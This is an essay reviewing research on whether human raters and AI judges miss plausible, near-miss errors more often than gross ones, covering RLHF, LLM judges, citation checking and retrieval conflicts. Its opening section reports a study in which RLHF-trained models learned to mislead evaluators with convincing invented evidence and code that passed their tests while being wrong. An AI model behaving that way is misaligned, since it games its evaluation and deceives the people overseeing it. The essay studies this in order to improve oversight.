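People's ratings of AI output could affect what models write later, because companies train models on those ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to write outputs that the second one scores highly. If people approve of minor errors more often than major ones, this training should discourage major errors more strongly. The errors that remain would then be mostly the kind people miss.

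*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether training makes errors harder to catch. It used two models with about 7 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and could run the programs on their own tests. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

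| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, rewarded by general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. For programs, the evaluators' approval and error rates both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all of the extra approvals must have gone to incorrect programs. The evaluators had become worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, not just more generous, even though they spent slightly longer on each program than before.

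The evaluators' comments suggest why. Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests, which fits how it was trained. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset, rather than for human approval itself. When they rewarded correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

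Wen and colleagues didn't compare small errors with large ones, but one of their examples shows that training can make an error harder to detect without making it smaller. For the same problem, the model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests before RLHF and 26.8% after. The later program was further from correct by that measure, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the earlier one had errors that were easy to find.

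More recent work asks whether better models make their mistakes easier to recognise. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well a model's explanations help a rater tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A rater judges each answer once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then sort the answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether the first judgment was. Their measure, v_bal, is the average share judged correctly with the explanation:

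v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

Among answers the rater initially accepted, v_TP covers the right ones and v_FP covers the wrong ones. Among answers the rater initially rejected, v_FN covers the right ones and v_TN covers the wrong ones. The equal weights matter when a model is usually right. If 90% of its answers are correct, a rater who accepts everything is 90% accurate but gets a v_bal of only 0.5, the same as guessing.

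Further training made models much more accurate without making their wrong answers consistently easier to recognise. One model, Tulu 3.1, went from 32% to 88% correct on school arithmetic problems. Its v_bal rose from 0.74 to 0.84, but only because raters got better at confirming its right answers. For wrong answers, the average of the two groups fell from 0.80 to 0.74. Across two models and four sets of questions, the change in that average ranged from −0.09 to +0.03.

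The differences between models were larger. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, raters who read the explanation then rejected 32% to 48% of the wrong answers they had first accepted from three small models, but only 5% to 17% of those from DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4 and Llama 4 Maverick, which are much larger. There were exceptions. On competition maths, for example, raters recognised Maverick's wrong answers more often than those of most of the small models. The maths results for the most accurate models are also uncertain, because a model that is right 98.5% of the time gives very few wrong answers to judge.

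Stronger models may also be wrong mainly on harder questions, where any rater would struggle. Sorting answers by the rater's first judgment only partly accounts for this. Wen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, because they used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training to calculate the share of wrong outputs accepted. Zhu and colleagues didn't vary the size of the errors either, so their result is about how convincing wrong answers are, not how close they are to the truth.

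Adding information reliably helped raters, but rewriting the explanations in a clearer style or a less certain tone did not. For maths, the researchers had a model compare each solution with other attempts at the same problem and point out where they disagreed. For factual questions, they added notes from a stronger model that had checked each claim. Both methods raised v_bal for all three models they tried.

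The raters in these experiments were language models, so the results may not fully apply to people. Zhu and colleagues checked this by having 19 university students judge 40 answers to competition maths problems, and found moderate agreement between the students and the models. But the explanations that helped the models didn't help the students, who judged 83.6% of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one.

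## Do AI judges miss small errors more often than large ones?

The most direct test of this question is Kumaran and colleagues' trivia experiment. For every question, Gemma 3 27B judged three planted answers from memory: a plausible one, one on the right topic but clearly wrong, and one from a different subject. It could reply only with "Y" or "N", so it couldn't reason in writing before answering. It also judged its own earlier answers, without being told they were its own.

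| Wrong answer | Accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 |
| On topic but clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 |
| Plausible | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 |
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 |

Gemma accepted nearly three times as many plausible wrong answers as clearly wrong ones, and about fifteen times as many as unrelated ones. All three kinds of planted answer covered the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the gap. This is strong evidence that Gemma accepts near-miss errors more often than gross ones.

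The exact figures are less certain, because the paper's accuracy scores suggest that up to 8% of the planted answers in a group were actually right. Even if all of these were plausible answers and Gemma accepted every one, it would still have accepted about 25% of the plausible answers that were wrong. The d′ of 5.08 is also rough. Together with c, it implies that Gemma accepted just under 1% of unrelated answers, not 2%, and at such low rates a difference of about twenty answers changes d′ a lot.

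Gemma may have accepted so many of its own mistakes mainly because it didn't know the right answers, and not because it wrote them. Its mistakes all come from questions it got wrong, while the planted answers cover every question, including the majority that Gemma could answer. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged their own and each other's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written each one. Even allowing for differences in how lenient the judges were and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the judge had written it. A judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own. But this result may have the same explanation, because a model's own mistakes again fall on questions that it gets wrong.

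### How a model detects a wrong answer

In the main experiment, Gemma rejected 32% of its own wrong answers. It isn't obvious how, since it always gave the answer it ranked as most probable.

Kumaran and colleagues explain this with a neuroscience theory in which one signal produces an answer and a second, partly separate signal evaluates the finished answer. They compare the two to recall and recognition. Someone who can't recall who directed a film may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

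To look for the second signal, they trained a simple classifier on Gemma's internal activity at the line break just after the answer, before Gemma had read the instruction to check it. The classifier scored 0.96 at predicting which wrong answers Gemma would later reject, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemma's stated confidence scored about 0.7. The probability Gemma assigned to the answer's words as it wrote them scored about 0.5, no better than guessing.

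The researchers also tested whether Gemma uses this activity. They replaced the answer's representation with an average, which cut d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. When they restored the original activity at the line break alone, d′ rose to 0.89. Removing only the activity at the line break did not lower d′, apparently because the last word of the answer carries the same information.

On this account, plausible errors get through because the second signal measures how well an answer fits the question, and a plausible answer fits fairly well. Gemma's stated confidence is consistent with this, averaging 0.31 for plausible answers, 0.12 for clearly wrong ones and 0.06 for unrelated ones. The idea resembles partial matching in people, who accept "Moses" in place of Noah because the two have so much in common. The experiments show where the signal is and that Gemma relies on it, but they don't show which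 features of an answer make the signal stronger or weaker.

### Are stronger models' errors harder to catch?

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on whole solutions to problems in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning, rather than on trivia answers only a few words long. Fifteen models solved the problems and then judged each other's solutions without seeing the right answers.

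The judges caught a much smaller share of the errors made by stronger models. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. For a fair comparison, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, and took one wrong solution per problem from each model. Judges also accepted slightly more correct solutions from stronger models. Part of the drop may therefore come from a general tendency to accept polished work, which is hard to measure because judges already accept nearly all the correct solutions.

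Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak models make visible mistakes, while strong models make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to find the chance that two numbers, each picked from the first six primes, have an even sum. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted the same case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the solution.

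To check this explanation, researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to search nearly 99,000 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mistakes and missing final answers. It found fewer in stronger models' solutions. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because GPT-4.1-mini is also an AI judge and may have overlooked mistakes in those solutions for the same reasons the other judges did. A better test would compare solutions by the same model with and without surface mistakes.

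Even if the explanation is right, it is about how well an error fits its context, not how far the error is from the truth. Whether or not a solution contradicts itself, its final answer can be close to the right one or far from it.

The drop from 68% to 17% may also be partly because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models as judges. They found that models better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. They count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, but they also found that checking helps less when the two models' solutions are more similar. Some of the 83% of Qwen3-32B's errors that Qwen2.5-72B missed could therefore be mistakes it would have made itself.

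But resemblance can't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-4o belongs to none of the other models' families and it also caught far fewer errors in the work of stronger models.

A faulty answer key could have a similar effect. If the key is wrong, correct solutions count as errors, and a judge that rightly accepts them would appear to miss errors. This would happen more often with strong models, because they write more correct solutions than weak ones. Using only problems that every model got wrong at least once makes this worse, because a problem with a wrong key would almost always qualify.

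*Hard2Verify* (2025) largely avoids both problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each from a different developer, wrote proofs for 80 mathematics olympiad problems. Human experts with access to the official solutions spent over 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps as right or wrong. The three models then judged the same steps. All three, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, caught errors most easily in the proofs by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. However, GPT-5 and Gemini both had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, even though GPT-5 wrote more proofs that were fully correct. A model's strength is therefore only a rough guide to how hard its errors are to catch.

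A stronger model can still leave fewer undetected errors, because it makes fewer errors overall. Suppose a weak model gets 40% of problems wrong and a strong one gets 10% wrong. If a judge misses 32% of the weak model's errors and 83% of the strong one's, as Qwen2.5-72B did, then 13% of the weak model's solutions are undetected errors, compared with 8% of the strong one's. But the judge contributes much less when the model is strong. Zhou and colleagues found that filtering solutions through a judge raised the strongest models' accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, and that for these models GPT-4o was little better as a filter than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

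### What if the judge knows the answer?

A judge that knows the correct answer and compares it with the claim should be no more likely to miss a small error than a large one. If the correct answer is 1937, 1936 and 1637 both fail to match it.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a judge without an answer key has to solve the question itself. In a simple version, the question has k possible answers, the judge finds the right one with probability p, and it accepts only an answer that matches its own. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other answers, then

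P(accept the correct answer) = p

P(accept a particular wrong answer) = (1 − p)/(k − 1)

A judge that is right 80% of the time on questions with four options accepts 80% of correct answers and about 7% of wrong ones, if its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. The 7% doesn't depend on how close a wrong answer is to the truth, so even an ignorant judge would miss small and large errors equally often if its mistakes were spread this way.

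Gemma clearly didn't work like this. Trivia questions have a huge number of possible answers, so the formula predicts that Gemma would almost never accept another model's wrong answer, but it accepted 31% of the plausible ones. One possible reason is that Gemma's own mistakes aren't spread evenly across the possible answers. A model that is unsure when the bridge opened is more likely to guess 1936 than 1637, so a near-miss is more likely to match its own mistake. Gemma also had to give its verdict at once, so it may have judged how well the answer fitted without working out its own. When it rejected a planted answer and the researchers asked for the right one, it answered correctly 83% to 89% of the time.

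Judges that can reason before their verdict often solve the problem first. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a model correctly answered 1/3 to a probability puzzle about swapping coloured balls between two bags, but GPT-4o, as the judge, worked out 1/5 and rejected the answer. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own working. Judges did worse than guessing on some hard logic problems. The formulas also predict this, because with three options, a judge that always gets the problem wrong will reject every correct answer and accept half of the wrong ones.

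A judge that can't work out the answer may also become too strict. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus judged answers about solar cell research without an answer key and rejected 31% of the correct ones, because it had no way to check the statistics.

However, a judge that can solve a problem may still miss mistakes in someone else's solution. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest maths problems in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but their accuracy as judges differed by about 10 percentage points. Stronger models' errors also remained harder to catch when Qwen2.5-72B was prompted to solve each problem before judging the solution. This is similar to knowledge neglect in people, who know that Noah built the ark but still answer when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it.

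More reasoning helps a judge apply its knowledge. Zhou and colleagues also tested two judges that reason at length before giving a verdict. These caught more errors on easier problems, where they were more likely to have the right answer, while the ordinary judges showed no such trend. Like the ordinary judges, they caught fewer errors in the work of stronger models. In *Hard2Verify*, the open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61 out of 100 with little reasoning and 75 with a lot, on a measure that combines the shares of right and wrong steps it judged correctly.

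Another approach gives the judge its own answer as a reference. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), this helped judges when their answer was right but made them worse when it was wrong, because they rejected correct answers that differed from their own. If a judge answers that the bridge opened in 1936, this method would make it more likely to accept that near-miss and reject the correct year.

### Tests of newer judges

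Gemma 3 and most of the models in Zhou and colleagues' experiment are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Researchers have tested several newer judges, but have compared different kinds of error rather than small and large versions of the same error.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* tested six judges on 4,618 definitions from an international standard and on a slightly falsified version of each, made by removing a phrase or replacing words with related ones. Five of the judges accepted at most about 10% of the falsified definitions, but they also rejected most of the correct ones, so the low acceptance rate alone doesn't show that they catch subtle errors. The d′ values below are calculated from the published rates.

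| Judge | Falsified definitions accepted | Correct definitions rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 4% | 84% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 4% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 62% | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 78% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 10% | 67% | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 25% | 1.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 missed about nine times as many falsified definitions as GPT-5.2 without reasoning, but it was slightly better at distinguishing correct definitions from false ones. GPT-5.2 caught nearly every error because it objected to almost everything it judged. A judge like this has almost no gap between its miss rates for small and large errors, since the rate for large errors can't fall much below 4%, but it also rejects most of the correct work.

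A judge that accepts nearly everything also shows little difference between how often it misses small errors and large ones. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it accepted 98% of the correct steps and caught only 14% of the wrong ones. Comparing small and large errors is therefore most informative for judges between these extremes.

Claude Opus 4.6 often accepted errors it had found. The researchers read its explanations for 50 of the falsified definitions it accepted, and in 31 it had addressed the altered part but judged the definition acceptable anyway. Near-misses might therefore also get through because a judge detects a small error but considers it too minor to matter, which is less likely with a gross error. If so, telling the judge how strict to be could help more than using a judge with better knowledge.

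Missing phrases were harder to catch than wrong words, as in Park and colleagues' experiment with AI explanations. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 52% of the definitions with a phrase removed and 17% of those with words replaced. Sixty-nine falsified definitions fooled all six judges, and 62 of those had a phrase missing. Some of these definitions may not be wrong, though. One defined a "conversational" system as one where "the interaction resembles a human dialog", leaving out that the interaction is between the user and the system. Many experts would probably accept that definition.

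Omissions can also go undetected in clinical tasks. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted faults in the work of AI agents doing such tasks. A majority vote of AI judges caught 87% of the faults. The benchmark's own grader, which isn't one of the AI judges, caught 91% but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check.

*JuICE* (2026) tests judges on natural errors instead of planted ones. These are cultural and language errors in stories, ideas and advice that models wrote for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Some are plain mistakes of fact or language. Others would seem fine to an outsider but wrong to a local reader, such as a character in a story set in Bangladesh going to a coffee shop instead of a roadside tea stall.

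The six best judges, which included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, caught 38% to 69% of the factual mistakes about a culture but only 19% to 31% of the cases where essential cultural context was missing. This is consistent with the idea that judges miss errors that look plausible to them. It is little evidence about the effect of an error's distance from the truth, because that distance is hard to measure for cultural details such as the difference between a coffee shop and a tea stall.

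Two AI models helped find the errors for *JuICE*, which could have biased the collection towards errors that AI judges can detect. Native speakers confirmed every error, and the same pattern appeared among the errors that people had found themselves. When the researchers gave one judge, Gemma 4 31B, definitions and examples of each kind of error, it caught 39% of all errors instead of 34%, but the share of its objections that were justified fell from 60% to 52%. It caught more of the culturally subtle errors in particular, though still fewer of them than of the plain mistakes.

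How much text a judge sees at a time also affects which errors it catches. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges of research agents' work, which they saw either one step or passage at a time or all together. Judging in small pieces worked better for local errors, such as missing evidence, which can get lost in a long report, while judging everything together worked better for errors that depend on the overall task, such as drifting off topic. A judge that reads the visitors' guide one sentence at a time could catch a date that is one year off but miss that the whole guide is about the wrong bridge.

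## Does giving the checker a source close the gap?

An AI judge working from memory accepts plausible errors more often than absurd ones. The obvious remedy is to give it the source so it can compare the claim with the text.

Researchers call this task fact verification. The checker receives a claim and a piece of evidence, and returns a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. For example, the sentence "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1937" supports the claim that the bridge opened in 1937 and refutes the claim that it opened in 1936. The claim that the mayor opened the bridge in 1937 gets "not enough information", because the sentence has no information about who opened it. That claim may still be true, so a true claim can fail the check if the evidence doesn't cover it.

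### Why researchers began to edit claims by a word or two

FEVER, a large collection of claims paired with sentences from Wikipedia, appeared in 2018. A year later, Schuster and colleagues showed that a model could get many of FEVER's verdicts right from the claim alone, as *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) recounts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) discusses a FEVER claim that shows how this might work. The claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. Most people could guess that this is false without looking anything up, because few true sentences about a holiday contain the word "incapable".

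A model that relies on such wording may catch clumsy negations, but it can't catch a changed date. Researchers therefore wrote tests in which the wording reveals less about the answer. FEVER 2.0 added claims written to make models fail, and contrast sets made small edits to existing test items to change the right answer. VitaminC (2021) paired claims with evidence so that a slight factual change decides the verdict. Fool Me Twice (2021) collected claims through a game in which players tried to fool each other.

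In the bridge example, such a pair could use the claim "The bridge opened before 1937" twice, once with evidence that it opened in 1936 and once with evidence that it opened in 1937. The first supports the claim and the second refutes it. A model that ignores the evidence must give the same verdict both times, so it can get only one right.

These datasets were a way to expose a shortcut. A test must include both small and large errors to show whether a source helps equally with each.

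### Small and large edits to the same report

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, built a test like this for AI systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. Their Deep-Research Citation Benchmark is one report on 25 topics, from calculus to beekeeping, with claims that cite web pages. They altered about 60% of the claims in 19 ways. Some changes were large, such as reversing a claim or making a quantity wrong by orders of magnitude. Others were slight, such as describing the Taylor series as a finite sum when the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one. Eight AI judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then decided whether each page supported its claim.

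Some gap remains even with a source. The judges rejected nearly all of the negations but only about 86% of the edits that Leung and colleagues call the subtlest, which gave credit to the wrong person or organisation, understated a figure, or mixed true and false elements.

But the size of the edit doesn't fully explain which errors the judges caught. They also rejected nearly every case of "semantic drift", which Leung and colleagues define as a subtle shift in meaning, and crediting the wrong person isn't obviously subtler than that. Leung and colleagues don't report rating the edits for subtlety before the test, so they may have called some of them subtle partly because the judges missed them. The paper also gives no separate detection rate for its "near miss" category, which covers claims that are right except for one key detail.

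The 86% may also be too high. After human review, only 18% of all the claims counted as supported by their page, although about 40% had never been altered. More than half of the unaltered claims must therefore have had a citation that didn't support them. The same was probably true of many altered claims before the edit, and a judge could reject those without noticing what had been changed.

The judges' more common error was rejecting good citations. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the claims that their page supported, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. Their published scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14% of the unsupported claims and GPT-OSS-120B only about 2%. Both therefore had a sensitivity (d′) of about 2, which means GPT-OSS-120B was stricter but no better at telling bad citations from good ones. These rates all come from one document and could be quite different for another.

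### Contradicted claims and unsupported claims

A judge can refute "finite sum" by finding one sentence in the textbook that conflicts with it. No sentence in the archive conflicts with the claim about the mayor, so to reject it the judge has to establish that nothing in the archive supports it, which is more like noticing a missing step in an argument.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, compared the two situations in legal writing. Lawyers often follow a case citation with a short explanation in brackets of what the court decided and why. They had a language model write 849 accurate explanations of decisions by New York's highest court, then versions that contradict the decision and versions that add something plausible that isn't in it. Seven models read the full decision and judged each explanation.

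| Model | Supported claims not accepted | Contradicted claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 1% | 1.18% | 9.55% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1% | 2.41% | 8.25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 3.37% | 3.67% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2% | 6.73% | 13.43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 4.42% | 48.76% |
| All seven models | 2.2% | 4.3% | 15.4% |

GLM-4.7 accepted unsupported claims eight times as often as contradicted ones. Across all seven models, the acceptance rates give a d′ of about 3.7 for contradicted claims and 3.0 for unsupported ones, both measured against the same supported claims. The models therefore weren't just stricter with contradictions.

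Among contradictions, the size of the change mattered little. The models correctly labelled 96% of the claims that reversed the court's ruling or reasoning, and 97% of those that only altered a condition, for instance by changing "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of". They did worst, at 86%, on claims that credited the majority's view to a dissenting judge or a dissenting judge's view to the majority. Among unsupported claims, they did worst, at 72%, on those that brought in a relevant earlier case that the decision never cites.

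Gemini 3 Flash accepted the two kinds of error at almost the same rate, so the gap isn't inevitable. However, Demir and Canbaz had used this model to extract the real explanations that served as examples for the dataset, which may have given it an advantage.

Some of the unsupported claims would not mislead anyone. One says an appeal concerned a driver who left the scene of a personal injury accident, while the decision mentions only the section of the traffic law that makes this an offence. A lawyer would probably call the claim accurate, but the test's strict rule counts accepting it as a mistake. Demir and Canbaz found this pattern repeatedly when they read the 27 claims that at least six of the models got wrong. The models had used their own knowledge to fill in what the decision left out, much as the reasoning models described earlier did with incomplete definitions.

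All the unsupported claims in this test were plausible, so it can't show whether implausible ones are easier to catch. *SIN-Bench* comes closer to showing this, since models there rejected nearly all the irrelevant evidence but little of the near-miss evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on the near-misses, at 42%, and several models scored close to zero. Random guessing would score 50%, so the models were usually accepting the near-miss evidence rather than guessing.

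In those near-miss items, the answer was correct and only the evidence fell short. A model that already has the right answer may not check carefully whether the passage proves it. The contrast is probably exaggerated, partly because other models had already disagreed on the near-misses. Some of the passages were also ambiguous rather than clearly insufficient, so accepting them wasn't always a mistake.

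Qiu and colleagues showed one way a model can learn to recognise only the obvious cases. They trained small fact-checking models on data in which every "not enough information" example had a placeholder instead of evidence. The models recognised the placeholders perfectly. But when the evidence was on topic but insufficient, they never answered "not enough information" in any of 15 training runs. They had learned to detect missing evidence, which is much easier than judging whether evidence is sufficient.

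Training on unrelated passages instead of placeholders helped only a little. One model then recognised 22% of 54 examples in which human reviewers had confirmed that related evidence was insufficient. Training on a mixture that included related but insufficient evidence raised this to about 92%. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, recognised 96% of the same examples before this training, partly because it judged evidence insufficient too often. After training with placeholders alone, it recognised 1%.

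These models are far weaker than current ones, but the result matters for interpreting test scores. A checker can score perfectly on "not enough information" because the test contains only blank or irrelevant evidence. In a pipeline, a model that writes a visitors' guide from an archive summary is more likely to add an unsupported detail about the right bridge than to cite an unrelated page.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

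Some false claims consist entirely of details that are in the source. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) looked for such claims in papers by AI agents that run their own experiments and write up the results. The researchers checked 211 reported results against the files the agents had left behind. They traced 158 to the right experiment. Six had no source in the files, and the remaining 47 were real numbers that belonged to something else. One paper credited its proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that a baseline method had achieved. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, which in the files was a running time of 1.57 seconds.

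Searching the files for the number rarely catches such errors, because the number is usually there. This search would have missed 50 of the 53.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 each claim with the three best-matching entries from the files. It accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable claims. All 19 were among the 47 misattributed numbers, a rate of 40%, and it accepted none of the six claims without a source. Six is too few for a reliable rate, but the difference is what one would expect if a matching number makes a claim look supported. The model also saw only three entries and couldn't open the rest of the files, which made its task harder.

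An exact checker, a program with no language model in it, certifies a number if the words around it in the paper sufficiently resemble the labels attached to the same number in the files. It accepted only seven of the 53, but it also certified only 49% of the traceable results, while Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95%. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.1 for the program and 2.0 for Claude, so the program let fewer errors through because it was much stricter. Its designers intended it to be strict and suggest using the two together.

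Misplaced credit was also among the hardest errors for the judges in Leung and colleagues' test, and swapping the majority and the dissent was the hardest contradiction for the models that read court decisions. In all these cases, most of the claim matches the source, but it connects a detail to the wrong person or thing. This resembles partial matching in the Moses illusion, except that the checker has the source.

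### Errors in a less prominent part of the claim

A claim can also be right in its main point and wrong in a less prominent detail. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a breast cancer trial that was open only to Japanese women with tumours larger than 2 cm. The false claim states the disease and tumour size correctly but says women could enrol regardless of their geographic or ethnic background. Liu and colleagues call such claims "compositionally infeasible". They suspected that models check the most prominent part of a claim and accept the whole claim if that part is correct. Ordinary test items can't reveal this, because the altered number or reversed trend is usually the most prominent part.

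They had GPT-5-mini write about 200 of these claims each for clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. One of the researchers removed those that were ambiguous or accidentally true. Eight commercial models then judged the rest, along with ordinary true and false claims from existing datasets. On all three kinds of source, every model caught a smaller share of the new errors than of the ordinary ones, by 2 to 27 percentage points. The smallest of these differences could be chance, but chance can't explain why all 24 were in the same direction.

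The largest drops were on charts. The table shows four of the models, with d′ calculated from the published rates.

| Model | True claims rejected | Ordinary false claims accepted | False claims with a less prominent error accepted | d′ for ordinary errors → less prominent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 8% | 12% | 1.6 → 1.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 22% | 16% | 27% | 1.8 → 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 5% | 17% | 1.7 → 1.0 |
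| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 13% | 39% | 1.8 → 1.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer than half as many of the less prominent errors as Gemini 3 Flash, but it also rejected nearly half of the true claims. The two models were about equally good at telling true from false. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they told Gemini to split each claim into parts and accept it only if the evidence supported every part. Gemini then caught more of the errors but also rejected more true claims, which moved its results closer to Claude's. Even with the strictest instructions, it caught fewer of the less prominent errors than it had of the ordinary ones.

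The measured drop in d′ is probably somewhat too large. On average, models were also more willing to accept true claims that combined several facts, so part of the effect is a greater readiness to accept such claims, whether right or wrong. Length doesn't seem to be the reason, since the models caught ordinary false claims about as often after the researchers rewrote them in a longer, more formal style.

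Liu and colleagues think the underlying problem is that models can't reliably combine separate facts. Listing the relevant facts for the models didn't consistently help. Explaining how the facts relate did help, and for trial reports and tables, spelling out the full conclusion brought the models close to perfect. But explaining how the facts relate may come close to giving the answer away. The breast cancer example also requires hardly any combining, because the line restricting the trial to Japanese women is enough to refute the claim. A judge that misses that line may not have checked the last part of the sentence.

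### Finding the right source

In most of these tests, the researchers gave the checker the right document. In practice, a system usually has to find that document first. Pavlíček and colleagues measured how this search affects accuracy, using a small open model with 9 billion parameters and 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and a set of real-world claims. When the model searched small stores of evidence selected by human annotators, nearly every search found what was needed. When it had to search the full collections, including about 20 million passages from Wikipedia, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. More elaborate search strategies didn't recover the lost accuracy.

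Having the right evidence didn't guarantee the right verdict either. With the small stores, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence did settle. The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It declined to decide in 15 of those cases. In the other 18 it decided, but automatic rules for catching inconsistent replies overturned its verdict. The Labor Day claim was one of those 18. The judge found the sentence that refutes the claim and correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

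A source therefore helps most with errors that are near-misses because they differ only slightly from the truth. The results for contradicted court decisions suggest that a judge with the right passage catches small conflicts about as well as large ones. A source helps much less with errors that are near-misses because they fit their context, such as a plausible addition about the mayor, a real figure that belongs to another bridge, or a wrong qualification at the end of an otherwise correct sentence. To catch those, the judge has to check every part of the claim and what each detail refers to, but current judges often accept a claim when most of it matches.

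The source may also contain the error. If the archive summary already gives 1936, a judge that compares the visitors' guide with the summary will find that they agree. Only a comparison with the archive itself would reveal the mistake.

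## Do models repeat small errors from their inputs more readily than large ones?

If the archive summary gives 1936 as the bridge's opening year, the model that writes the visitors' guide may copy it without checking. It may be less likely to do that if the summary gives 1637.

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model answers from them. Developers use RAG to supply facts too recent or too obscure for the model to have learned in training. Sometimes a document contradicts what the model did learn, which researchers call a context–memory conflict. The model then has to choose between the two, often with nothing to show which is right.

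### Altered doses, records and names

*ClashEval* tests which one models choose. Wu and colleagues collected 1,294 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer. The questions covered drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and years, names and cities from Wikipedia. They changed the answer in the passage by set degrees, for example multiplying a dose by a factor between 0.1 and 10. They replaced Miami with Fort Lauderdale as a slight change, the invented city of Marisole as a significant one, and Miameme as a comical one.

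In all six domains, the model adopted a document's value less often the further that value was from the answer the model gave without the document. GPT-4 also adopted the document's value less often when it was more confident in its own answer, by 2.3 percentage points on average for every 10 points of probability. The effect of distance appeared among both its more confident and its less confident answers, so confidence alone doesn't explain it.

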